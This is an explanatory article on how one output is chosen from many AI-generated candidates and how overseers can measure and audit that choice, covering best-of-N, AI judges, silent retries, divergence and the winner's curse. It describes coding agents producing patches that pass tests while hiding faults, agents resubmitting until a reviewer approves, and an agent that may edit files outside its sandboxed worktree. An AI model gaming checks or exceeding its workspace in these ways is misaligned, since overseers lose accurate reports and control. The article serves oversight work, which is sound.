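# How one output is selected from many AI-generated candidates, and how that choice is overseen

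## What a selection step is, where it occurs and what its overseers see

Most generative AI systems give a different output each time they run on the same task, because the software draws each piece of the output partly at random. Developers and users therefore have a system produce several answers, patches, proofs or designs for one task, and then a test, a scoring model, another AI or a person picks the one to use. This pick is the *selection step*. It often improves results, and anyone can add one with a few lines of code or a second chat window, without access to the inside of the model. It also determines what everyone later in the process sees.

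For example, a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to repair a login test that fails about one time in ten. The agent makes four separate attempts, each in its own copy of the code, and in each one it keeps editing until the tests pass. Attempt 1 reruns the failing test up to three times, so the test passes but the fault remains. Attempts 2 and 4 both add a half-second wait before the check. In attempt 3, the agent finds that two pieces of code can write the same session record at the same time, and it puts a lock around the record. A second language model reads the four patches and picks attempt 3. A colleague then receives only attempt 3, as a proposed change to the project, and approves it.

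Each of the four patches is a *candidate*, and together they make up the *pool*. The pool includes everything the agent generated for the task, so a fifth attempt that crashed, or that the developer stopped halfway, would also belong to it. The second language model is the *selector*. The *criterion* is its instruction to say which patch best removes the cause of the failure. Attempts 1, 2 and 4 are *rejects*. The colleague is the *reviewer*, who approves or refuses the chosen output after selection.

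Of the agent's four attempts, one hid the fault and two worked around it, but the colleague sees only the chosen patch, which makes the agent look like a careful engineer. Anyone deciding how far to trust this agent with a single attempt and no judge needs to see all four attempts. The colleague also cannot tell whether the judge chose well. On the day before a release, for example, the half-second wait might have been the safer change.

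### Four rules for picking

Four basic rules cover most selection steps, and they can disagree about the same pool.

- *Accept the first that passes.* The system generates a candidate, runs a check on it, and stops as soon as one succeeds. If the check is a green test and the attempts come in order, attempt 1 goes out with the fault still in place.
- *Take the highest score.* Something gives each candidate a number or a rank, and the top one wins. *Best-of-N* means generating N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. Here the judge ranked attempt 3 first, with N equal to four.
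- *Take the majority answer.* The most frequent answer in the pool wins. Attempts 2 and 4 agree, so the half-second wait wins.
- *Let a person pick.* The developer might take any of the four, perhaps because the patch is short or the style is familiar, and usually nobody writes the reason down.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) gives exact forms of the score and majority rules. Y is an output, r(Y) is its score, and f(Y) is its final answer, such as the option chosen in a multiple-choice question. Best-of-N returns the f(Y) of the output with the largest r(Y). Majority voting returns the most common f(Y), regardless of score. A hybrid, weighted best-of-N, adds up the scores of all outputs that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose three outputs give the answer 12 with a score of 0.2 each, and one gives 15 with a score of 0.5. Best-of-N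 returns 15. Majority voting returns 12, and so does weighted best-of-N, because the total for 12 is 0.6 and the total for 15 is 0.5.

The function f is easy to write for sums but hard for patches, because two patches almost never match character for character. Someone has to decide when two patches count as the same answer, for example when they take the same general approach or behave the same way on a set of inputs. That decision is part of the criterion and can change which patch is selected.

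### Scores, proxies and Goodhart's law

A *reward model* gives an output a numerical score. Its developers train it, usually on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. An *AI judge* is a language model instructed to grade or compare candidates, and it can give reasons. Part of a judge's criterion is written in its prompt, which anyone with access can read or quickly change. A reward model has no such text, so overseers have to test it on examples to learn what it favours.

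The developer in the example wants a login that works, but a test suite can only show whether the tests pass. Passing the tests is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Every selector relies on a proxy, including the tired person who prefers the shorter patch. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The popular form of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

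In ordinary work, a patch that passes the test usually fixes the login too, because few people write a patch just to pass the test. But a process that generates patches until one passes will accept any patch that does, including one that only hides the fault. The agent behind attempt 1 need not have intended to deceive anyone. Among enough varied patches, a few will pass without fixing the fault, and the test cannot distinguish them from the rest. How strongly a selection step pushes towards its proxy depends on the rule and the number of candidates, both of which can be measured.

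For questions with one right answer, Rakhsha and colleagues state that best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring candidate, returns the correct answer when a correct output scores higher than every wrong one. With a perfect reward model, one correct output in the pool is enough. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, picking by score does no better than picking at random.

Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes. On one mathematics question, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 30% of the time with a single output. Selecting with the reward model ArmoRM raised that figure, but it stayed below 80% even with large pools. A bigger pool holds more correct outputs, but also more wrong ones that might outscore them. In a test of 500 questions with 64 candidates each, the chance of success lay between 10% and 90% on about 175 questions. Running the same procedure twice on one of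 those questions could easily return a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The models in these experiments were small, and the percentages will not carry over to a current coding agent, but the comparison between the two highest scores applies wherever candidates divide into right and wrong.

### Selection, training and generation

Selecting among a model's outputs does not change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the developer's team had switched off the judge, or told it to prefer the shortest patch, the colleague might have received a different patch from the same model. The training logs, the model's version number and the results of any safety tests on the model alone would have been the same, so an investigator who looked only at those records would find no sign of the change. Selection affects weights only when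 someone trains a later model on the chosen outputs.

Selection is also distinct from generation, although a user who sees only one answer can't tell them apart. The generating model determines which candidates are likely to appear, and the selector then chooses which of them anyone sees. Rakhsha and colleagues showed that selection matters on its own by changing only the rule for picking an answer, while keeping the same generated outputs and scores. Their rule draws many small random subsets from the pool, takes the top scorer in each, and returns the answer that wins most often. It beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generating model and reward model. It needed a little extra computation on an ordinary processor and no new output from the language model.

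A statement such as "the model solves 70% of these tasks" is incomplete without a description of any selection step. Researchers use *pass@1* for the accuracy of a single output with no selection, which describes the generator alone. A product that generates four candidates and keeps one is a different system with a different accuracy. It may also have different faults, because the selector can favour some faults and remove others.

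### Parallel attempts in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can make several parallel attempts at a task. In its announcement of the feature, which a forum user copied into *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI invited people to explore possible solutions and "pick the best approach", so the person made the selection. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* listed an `--attempts` setting for tasks in its cloud service, which takes a value from 1 to 4 and is described as "best-of-N".

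Some users have asked another model to choose. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber describes asking Codex for four versions of each change, then pasting the original request and all four patches into a separate conversation with GPT-5. The subscriber labels the patches "code 1", "code 2" and so on, and asks which one best carries out the request. Sometimes the reply also contains corrections, which the subscriber sends to Codex as follow-up requests. This is a real example of the opening case, and it is awkward to oversee because the criterion is a sentence in a private chat, the codebase receives only one patch, and Codex has no part in the comparison.

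Codex's documented records contain little information about selection. OpenAI's documentation says the list of recent cloud tasks can include each task's title, status, summary and a field named `attempt_total`. An overseer can therefore learn how many attempts a task had, but none of the listed fields shows which attempt was selected or why. The command `codex apply` applies the most recent patch from a cloud task to the user's own files. If the task had four attempts, it is worth checking which one produced that patch and whether anyone chose it.

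The selector inside a product can change quickly, as it did in Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents. (The product is now called Grok Build and keeps its agent harness, the software that runs the agents, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Version 2.0 added parallel agents in October 2025, each in its own *worktree*, a separate working copy of a project's files. Version 2.2 added an automatic judge. According to the release notes, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*, the editor waited for every parallel agent to finish, evaluated all the runs, recommended one, and explained why in a comment.

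One user asked whether Cursor's judge preferred small changes, a certain coding style or a cheaper model. Cursor replied on its forum that the judge analysed the logic of each solution and explored the codebase to confirm that the solution was correct, but did not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost. A team that cared about any of those four would have had to check for it separately, and would have had no reason to do so without reading that reply. A user on Windows also reported that the thumbs-up icon marking the judge's recommendation never appeared, and another user traced the same problem to a display that needed reloading.

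In 2026 Cursor replaced that judge. *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, by Cursor engineer Gomes (2026), describes the new arrangement, in which a prompt of around 40 lines replaces perhaps 4,000 lines of code. The user types `/best-of-n` and names several models. A parent agent starts one sub-agent for each model, waits for all of them to finish, then compares the results, offers criticism or grades, and helps the user choose. Gomes considers the new judging far superior because the parent knows more about what each sub-agent did, but he gives no measurements to support this.

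The change matters to an overseer for two reasons. First, Cursor keeps the new prompt on its own servers so that it can improve the prompt without users having to update the editor. The criterion can therefore change overnight while the editor version and all the models stay the same. Second, the old code prevented an agent from touching files outside its own worktree, but the new prompt only instructs the agent to stay there. Gomes says that over a long session an agent may forget this and start editing the main copy. If it does, its edits can remain in the project even if its candidate loses the comparison.

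Cursor's *Worktrees* specifies that `/best-of-n` only compares runs, and that the user picks a winner and brings its changes into the main copy. The rejected runs' worktrees stay on the machine until an automatic cleanup removes the oldest worktrees above a default limit of 25.

### Steps without a label

Codex and Cursor at least announce that several attempts exist. Many selection steps have no button and no name.

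Silent retries are probably the most common kind of selection step. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* described the company's first Codex model as able to run tests repeatedly until they passed. Each round produces a version of the code, and the agent keeps the first one that passes. This is the accept-the-first rule, applied within what the user counts as a single attempt. The versions are not independent draws, since the agent learns from each failure before trying again, but the process still stops when the tests pass. Ordinary software does something similar when it discards a reply in the wrong format and asks the model again.

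A user who presses "regenerate" until a chatbot gives a satisfactory answer is a selector too. The pool is every answer the chatbot gave, the criterion is whatever made the user stop, and the person who later receives the text sees one answer. Suppose someone asks five times whether a contract clause is enforceable and keeps the only "yes". That "yes" may be an ordinary output of the model, and the evidence that it was the exception is in the four answers the user discarded.

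Runs that end early also distort the count. When a time limit, a spending cap or an impatient user stops a run, the judge compares only the remaining ones. If six runs started and a time limit stopped two before they reached the judge, the time limit also selected for speed. Slow runs may differ from quick ones in ways that matter, for instance if they were slow because they included thorough testing.

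The wording of a request can be enough to start a selection step. According to Coder's *Best of N*, when a user of the company's agent tool Mux writes "best of 3" in a request, three sub-agents work on the same task. The parent agent waits for them and then synthesizes the strongest result. Searching configuration files would not reveal this step, because the instruction is in the request. Synthesis also produces an output that was not in the original pool, as happens when a Cursor user asks the parent agent to combine parts of different models' patches. The combined output needs its own tests, because the tests each candidate passed separately don't show that the combination works.

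### How to list every selection step in a system

The aim is to list every selection step separately, including those that nobody designed. This requires access to code, prompts, usage logs and a few actual users.

1. Write down each kind of output that people act on, such as merged patches, sent replies or published images. For each, work backwards and ask what else anyone generated for the same task.
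2. Search the code and settings for counts and loops: attempts, samples, retries, time limits, spending caps, fallbacks to a second model.
3. Search the prompts for words such as "best of", "compare", "rank" and "choose". Ask vendors about prompts that they keep on their own servers, and about how they announce changes to them.
4. Compare the number of runs in the usage logs with the number of outputs that went into use. If 10,000 runs stand behind 2,500 merged patches, something discarded three runs out of four, and someone should be able to name it. Count whole runs here, since an agent calls its model many times within one run.
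5. Sit beside users for a few real tasks. Note each press of "regenerate", each run they stop, and each time they paste several outputs into another chat. System logs will miss some of this.
6. For every step found, record who selects, by what criterion, from how many candidates, what happens to the rejects and who sees them. Give separate figures for candidates started, finished and compared. Confirm which model produced each one, because a run can fall back to a default model without telling the user.
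7. Put the steps in order and multiply. Four attempts with up to five internal versions each make up to 20 candidates, and a developer who dislikes the first round and repeats it brings the total to 40.
8. Date the list. Go through it again whenever a model, a prompt or a product version changes, and at fixed intervals where a vendor can alter the criterion unseen.

"Unknown" is a valid entry at step 6 because it shows where to add logging. For the login repair, the procedure identifies two selection steps, although the developer would probably have mentioned only the second.

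| | Test loop inside each attempt | Choice among the four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The test suite | A second language model, as AI judge |
| By what criterion | All tests pass | Which patch best removes the cause of the failure |
| From how many | Unknown; nobody counted the versions | Four started, four finished, four compared |
| What happens to the rejects | The next edit overwrites them | They stay in their separate copies until a cleanup |
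| Who sees them | The agent, while it works | The judge, and the developer if they open the copies; the colleague sees none |

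## Measuring how strongly a selection step pushes

An overseer who knows how many candidates a step compares can use simple arithmetic to calculate how far the step can move what people receive away from the model's ordinary output. The figures below depend only on N, the number of candidates. They assume that the candidates are independent draws for the same task, that the selector keeps the highest-scoring one, and that ties are rare. "Top" and "win" refer to the selector's own scores.

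| N | Bits, log2 N | Divergence in nats, at most ln N − (N−1)/N | Chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs | Win rate against a single output, at most N/(N+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 4% | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 15% | 94% |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 47% | 98% |

### Bits, divergence and the top 1%

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how improbable a result would be if nobody had aimed for it. The score is the number of times the full range of possible outcomes must be halved to reach the share that ranks at least as high as the result. A result in the top eighth scores 3 *bits*. A typical best-of-N winner lies near the top 1/N of the model's ordinary outputs, so the selection step applies about log2 N bits. Each doubling of N adds one bit, so going from 4 candidates to 8 adds as much as going from 64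 to 128. The figure is nominal because roughly a third of pools contain nothing from the top 1/N.

The *divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes that variation into account. It compares the model's own probability distribution over outputs with the distribution after the selector is added. Each output has a ratio, its probability with selection divided by its probability without, and the divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that selection delivers. A divergence of zero means that selection changes nothing. The divergence is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

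OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives ln N − (N−1)/N as the exact divergence of best-of-N when every individual output has negligible probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which always scores higher. Selection can at most raise that output's probability from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at N=64 and keeps growing with N. The formula was similarly loose when Google's Gemma 2 model answered "What is the capital of France?". It is close to exact for patches and long texts, because a model rarely produces the same one twice.

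Divergence also allows a rough comparison between selection and training. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before real quality started to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence. OpenAI warned that "not all nats are equal", because two methods with the same divergence can change the outputs in different ways. The 10-nat figure therefore doesn't establish a safe limit for selection.

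An easier measure to explain is the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs, ranked by the selector's score. Each candidate has a 99% chance of falling outside the top 1%, so all N fall outside it with probability 0.99^N, and the winner comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^N. At N=64, this happens nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to criticise the usual tests of reward models, which average over outputs that selection almost never returns. Checks of a best-of-64 selector should therefore focus much of their effort on its highest-scoring outputs, where its errors may differ from those elsewhere.

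The same calculation works for rare flaws. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns the top score. With 64 candidates, the trick appears in about 6% of chosen outputs, roughly 62 times its ordinary rate. Best-of-N can't multiply the rate of any kind of output by more than N, which is 64 here.

The last column of the table shows how often the best-of-N winner would outscore one more output drawn without selection. By symmetry, the extra output has a 1/(N+1) chance of being the best of the N+1 outputs, so the winner outscores it with probability N/(N+1), or less if ties are possible.

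### When the step stops at the first pass

When a step generates candidates until one passes a check, the strength of selection depends on the pass rate, w, rather than on N. According to Beirami and colleagues, the divergence of this rule is ln(1/w), and it takes 1/w candidates on average. If 60% of ordinary patches pass a test, the divergence is 0.51 nats, however many retries the system allows. If only 25% pass, it is 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4, although the retry rule also uses four candidates on average. Best-of-4 must return one of its four candidates even if all are poor, while the retry rule continues until one passes.

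A pass/fail selector has the same limit when it chooses from a fixed pool. If 60% of 64 patches pass a test, about 38 remain tied, so the test provides about 0.7 bits of selection rather than the 6 bits needed to single out one patch. Whatever breaks the tie is a further selection step with its own criterion.

Retry logs are enough to estimate the divergence when the pass rate is unknown. Each task that first passed on attempt M contributes the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1), which is 0 for a pass on the first attempt and 1.5 for a pass on the third. Beirami and colleagues show that the average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. The estimate requires a fresh draw at each attempt, so it does not apply to a coding agent that keeps editing the same patch.

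### The winner's curse

The top-scoring candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests, because luck helped it win. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions for something worth the same to every bidder, where the bidder who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

We treat each candidate's score as its quality plus an error. We measure both from their averages for the task, so each has an average of zero, and assume they are independent and normally distributed (they follow bell curves). The derivation has three steps.

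1. The variance of the scores is the variance of quality plus the variance of the errors. The winner's expected score is the square root of that sum, multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This multiplier is 1.03 for N=4 and 1.77 for N=16.
2. Call the share of the score variance that comes from quality the *reliability*, λ. For normal variables, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of λ times s. The remainder is its expected error.
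3. The selector looked only at the scores, so the same holds for the winner. Its expected quality is λ times its expected score, and the fraction 1 − λ of its apparent lead is luck.

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. With N = 16, the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Reliability is one half, so the winner's expected quality is 1.25, and half the apparent gain is luck. Picking the highest score introduces this bias, even though no individual score was biased beforehand, because a candidate whose error raised its score is more likely to win.

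The noisy selector's pick still has an expected quality of 1.25, compared with 0 for a random pick and 1.77 for a perfect selector, so it achieves 71% of the possible improvement. Under these assumptions more candidates always help, though large errors at the top of the range can reverse that. Because of the winner's curse, however, the winner's own score overstates its quality, giving an estimate of 2.50 instead of 1.25.

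*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and managers choose the highest. In its basic example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment, the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, is also 0.85. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. The curse is therefore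 worst when the candidates are about equally good, which is common when one model produces all of them.

Assuming that only half of a winner's lead is luck can be optimistic. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt the correlation was 0.27, and selecting by the judge's scores captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made. In the normal model, reliability is the square of the within-prompt correlation, so about 7% of a winner's lead under this judge would be real.

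Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen models write batches of four alternative instructions for a task, picked the best of each batch on one set of questions, and scored it again on a different set. When the first set had 16 questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the batch average, depending on the model and task. A larger first set reduces the error in each score and so raises λ.

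The first of two ways to get a fairer figure is to shrink the winner's lead by multiplying it by an estimate of λ. This is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommended. In one of Hu and Tang's tests, it reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 percentage points to within 0.6. Estimating λ requires careful quality checks on some complete pools, including the rejects, because the winners alone cover too narrow a range of scores.

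The second remedy is to score the winner again with a check that had no part in choosing it. In the worked example, a new, independent score would average 1.25. Running the same AI judge again is a weaker remedy. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates a judge's lasting preferences from the chance variation between its judgments. A repeat run changes only the chance variation, so a judge that overrates long answers will overrate a long winner again.

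### Counting N across several stages

When selection happens in stages, the N at the last stage is often smaller than the total number of candidates. Suppose a service generates four candidates for each request and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A script calls the service three times and keeps the highest-scoring result, using the same reward model. A nightly job runs the script five times and does the same. The nightly job is labeled "best of 5" in its settings, but its final output has the highest score among 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 candidates. This is 5.9 bits of selection, compared with 2.3 bits for the best of 5.

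Multiplying the factors is exact here because every call draws fresh candidates and every stage ranks them by the same scores. When a stage keeps several candidates, its factor is the number going in divided by the number coming out. For example, cutting 60 candidates to 10 and then to 1 gives 6 × 10 = 60, the same as choosing 1 from 60 in a single step.

A process with the same three numbers can be weaker. Suppose an agent drafts four plans and keeps one, writes three implementations of that plan and keeps one, then tries five ways of tidying the code and keeps one. There are 60 possible routes through these choices, but the agent generates only 12 candidates and never implements the three rejected plans. In this case, the bounds on the divergence at each stage add up. Beirami and colleagues prove this for text that a model generates and selects block by block, and the same reasoning covers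 stages of unequal size. The total bound is 0.64 + 0.43 + 0.81 = 1.88 nats, compared with 3.11 for a true best-of-60.

#### Near-duplicates

A large pool may contain few distinct ideas. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, asked a model for 512 criticisms of each of ten scientific papers. Only 656 of the 5,120 criticisms differed in meaning, or about 66 per paper. Choosing one of a paper's 512 criticisms therefore looks like 9 bits of selection, but is closer to 6 if only distinct criticisms are counted. An overseer should report both the total number of candidates and the number of distinct ones.

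Candidates that start from a common draft are not independent draws. If that draft accounts for three quarters of the variance in their scores, the winner beats the pool average by only half as much as it would among independent candidates.

For selection on a single task, N fresh draws from a language model count as N, without the standard *effective sample size* correction from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between members of a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this correction to repeated answers from a language model, but only to estimate the model's accuracy on a benchmark. Across a benchmark, attempts at the same problem resemble one another mainly because some problems are harder than others. Within one problem, Bay and Yearick found the dependence between fresh draws to be close to zero.

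#### Different criteria

If tests cut four patches to one, an AI judge picks the most readable of three such survivors, and a manager picks the shortest of five patches chosen this way, the factors multiply to 60. But the final patch need not be in the top sixtieth by any of the three standards, so it is better here to list the factors separately, as 4 for tests, 3 for readability and 5 for length. A time limit that stops two of six runs should also be listed, as a factor of 1.5 for speed.

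Two stages with different names may also apply nearly the same criterion. Two AI judges built on one model are likely to share many preferences. An evaluator who sits at two stages brings the same bias to both, as Arbuzov points out, so the stages' factors do multiply for that bias.

#### Search that uses earlier scores

Many systems show the generator how its previous candidates scored and ask for something better. The later candidates are no longer draws from the original model, so N no longer limits how far the output can move. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error in such searches: picking a winner within a round, testing repeatedly, and letting new candidates depend on earlier results. The number of candidates in a round reflects only the first source. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that reusing the same test questions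 also undermines the usual statistical guarantees.

Even without feedback of this kind, the effects of frequent small choices add up. A system that writes a text in ten blocks and keeps the best of four versions of each block generates only 40 blocks, but its divergence can reach 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-N would need about 1,600 complete texts to reach the same divergence.

Up to 40 is the right pool size to log for the login repair, but this wasn't a one-in-40 selection, because within each attempt the agent wrote each new version after seeing how the previous one failed.

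With Yudkowsky's definition, an evaluator can measure such a search without counting its steps. The evaluator has the model generate 1,000 ordinary outputs for the same task, scores them with the same selector, and counts how many score at least as high as the one the search produced. If two do, the search achieved log2(1,000/2), or about 9 bits. If none do, the evaluator can only say that the search probably achieved more than about 10 bits. This takes 1,000 extra outputs per task, so it suits an occasional audit of a few tasks.

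### The same push in another direction

The figures in the table measure how strongly a selection step pushes, but not the direction, which depends on the selector's criterion. If a selector's ranking were reversed, so that it always returned the candidate it used to place last, every figure would stay the same. In the login repair, a judge that preferred the shortest patch would apply the same 2 bits as the one that looked for the cause.

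A selection record therefore needs to state the criterion alongside N, in the exact wording or version that the selector used. An overseer who has both can then examine the outputs that score unusually well by that criterion, especially those in the top 1% if N is 64.

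## Selecting with tests and other pass-or-fail checks

The simplest criterion a selector can apply is pass or fail. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. An *approval gate* is a point where a person, a rule or another AI must approve an output before it goes further.

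Such checks can be wrong in two ways. A *false accept* is a faulty output that passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which a patch had to give a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 AI-written patches passed even though they never converted the password to text and would fail if it were stored as a number. A *false reject* is a working output that fails, for example because a test requires the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified.

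### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often a pass-or-fail selection step returns a correct result. It needs three rates:

- p, the chance that a single candidate is correct;
- t, the true accept rate, which is the share of correct candidates that pass;
- f, the false accept rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that pass.

The probability that a candidate is correct and passes is a = tp. The probability that it is wrong and passes is f(1−p). Its total probability of passing is therefore s = a + f(1−p).

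Suppose the system generates candidates one at a time, keeps the first that passes, and gives up after N. For candidate number k to be the one returned, the check must reject the k−1 candidates before it, which happens with probability (1−s)^(k−1) if the candidates are independent. Candidate k must then be correct and pass, which has probability a. Adding up the cases from k = 1 to k = N gives a geometric series:

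success = a + a(1−s) + ... + a(1−s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1−s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1−s)^N is the chance that at least one candidate passes. The factor a/s is the share of passing candidates that are correct. As N grows, the chance of a pass approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*. The same formula holds when the system generates all N candidates and picks at random among those that pass. Iyengar proves this by giving every candidate a random arrival time, so that each passing candidate is equally likely to be the earliest.

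With p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, a is 0.19, s is 0.27 and the ceiling is 70%.

| N | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% | 28% |
| 16 | 70% | 29% | 1% |

The check rejects nine in ten wrong candidates, yet 30% of the candidates that pass are wrong, because the generator produces four wrong candidates for every correct one. Raising the number of attempts from N = 1 to N = 16 doesn't change that share. It multiplies both correct and wrong results by 3.7 and reduces only the number of tasks without a result. A dashboard that shows only the pass rate would show an improvement from 27% to 99%.

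The ceiling is easier to work with as odds. The odds that an accepted result is correct are p/(1−p) multiplied by t/f, which here is 0.25 × 9.5, or about 2.4 to 1. Raising t from 0.95 to 1 lifts the ceiling by only one point, to 71%, while halving f lifts it to 83%.

### Resubmitting until someone approves

The derivation also applies when the check isn't a program. Suppose a coding agent sends a patch to a reviewer and sends a new version after each refusal, up to 16 times. If the reviewer approves 95% of good versions and 10% of bad ones, the table applies unchanged, and 29% of tasks end with the reviewer approving a bad patch.

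The effect is clearest when the agent cannot do the task at all, so that p is zero and every version is bad. The chance that the reviewer approves one of them is 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% after four versions and 81% after 16, even though the reviewer is equally careful each time. Per-version statistics would correctly show that this reviewer rejects 90% of bad work. An overseer who wants to know how many bad patches get in has to count per task, which requires linking each resubmission to the versions before it.

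Real resubmissions are not independent draws, so results can be better or worse than the formula predicts. A refusal with reasons helps an agent fix the actual fault, which raises p. But the agent also learns what this reviewer looks at and may address only that in the next version, which raises f. A reviewer who remembers earlier versions may become stricter, or tired. The formula is a baseline for comparison with the approval log, and it applies most directly when each version goes to a new reviewer or to an AI reviewer with no memory of the previous ones.

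### Passes that took many attempts

The worked example assumes that every task is equally difficult. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, which makes a late pass weaker evidence that the result is correct than an early one. If t and f stay as above, but the generator is right 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, then 12% of the results that pass at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 65% of those that pass at the fifth. The error rate is higher at the fifth attempt because almost all the easy tasks have passed by then.

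Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern when people rechecked mathematics solutions that an automatic check had accepted. Of the accepted solutions, 28% were wrong when a pass took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two AI judges rechecked the same solutions and rated only 24% and 13% of the five-to-eight-attempt group as wrong.

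In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan first made the point that fallible checks limit what repeated sampling can achieve. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. Stroebl and colleagues had models write solutions to short Python exercises, checked them with the exercises' original unit tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which passing solutions were correct. One false accept was a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list, which also cut off their decimals. This error didn't show up in the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

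Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when the harm from accepting a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. The best number was often below 10, and it was zero when the harm was high enough. The models are now old and the exercises are easy for current ones, so these numbers are out of date, but the ceiling behind them depends only on p, t and f.

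### How often current test suites are wrong

Larger programming tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Yu and colleagues built stronger tests by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests to catch the ones that the existing tests missed. They ran the stronger tests on the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and 2,184 of them, or 20%, failed. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

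Some of those rejections may be mistakes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that before the main evaluation, 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to particular details of the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests. Adding required tests can shrink the set of patches accepted from a fixed pool but cannot enlarge it. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the new tests require the right behavior.

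Other audits have found errors in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that enforce details the task never mentions, which lowers t, and others have tests that check too little of the requested feature, which raises f. OpenAI's earlier *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited had tests that reject working solutions. It audited only the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed, where such tests are most likely to be found.

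Maintainers may also reject a correct patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have refused roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure describes the patches as first submitted. An overseer therefore cannot assign fixed values to t and f until someone decides what "correct" covers.

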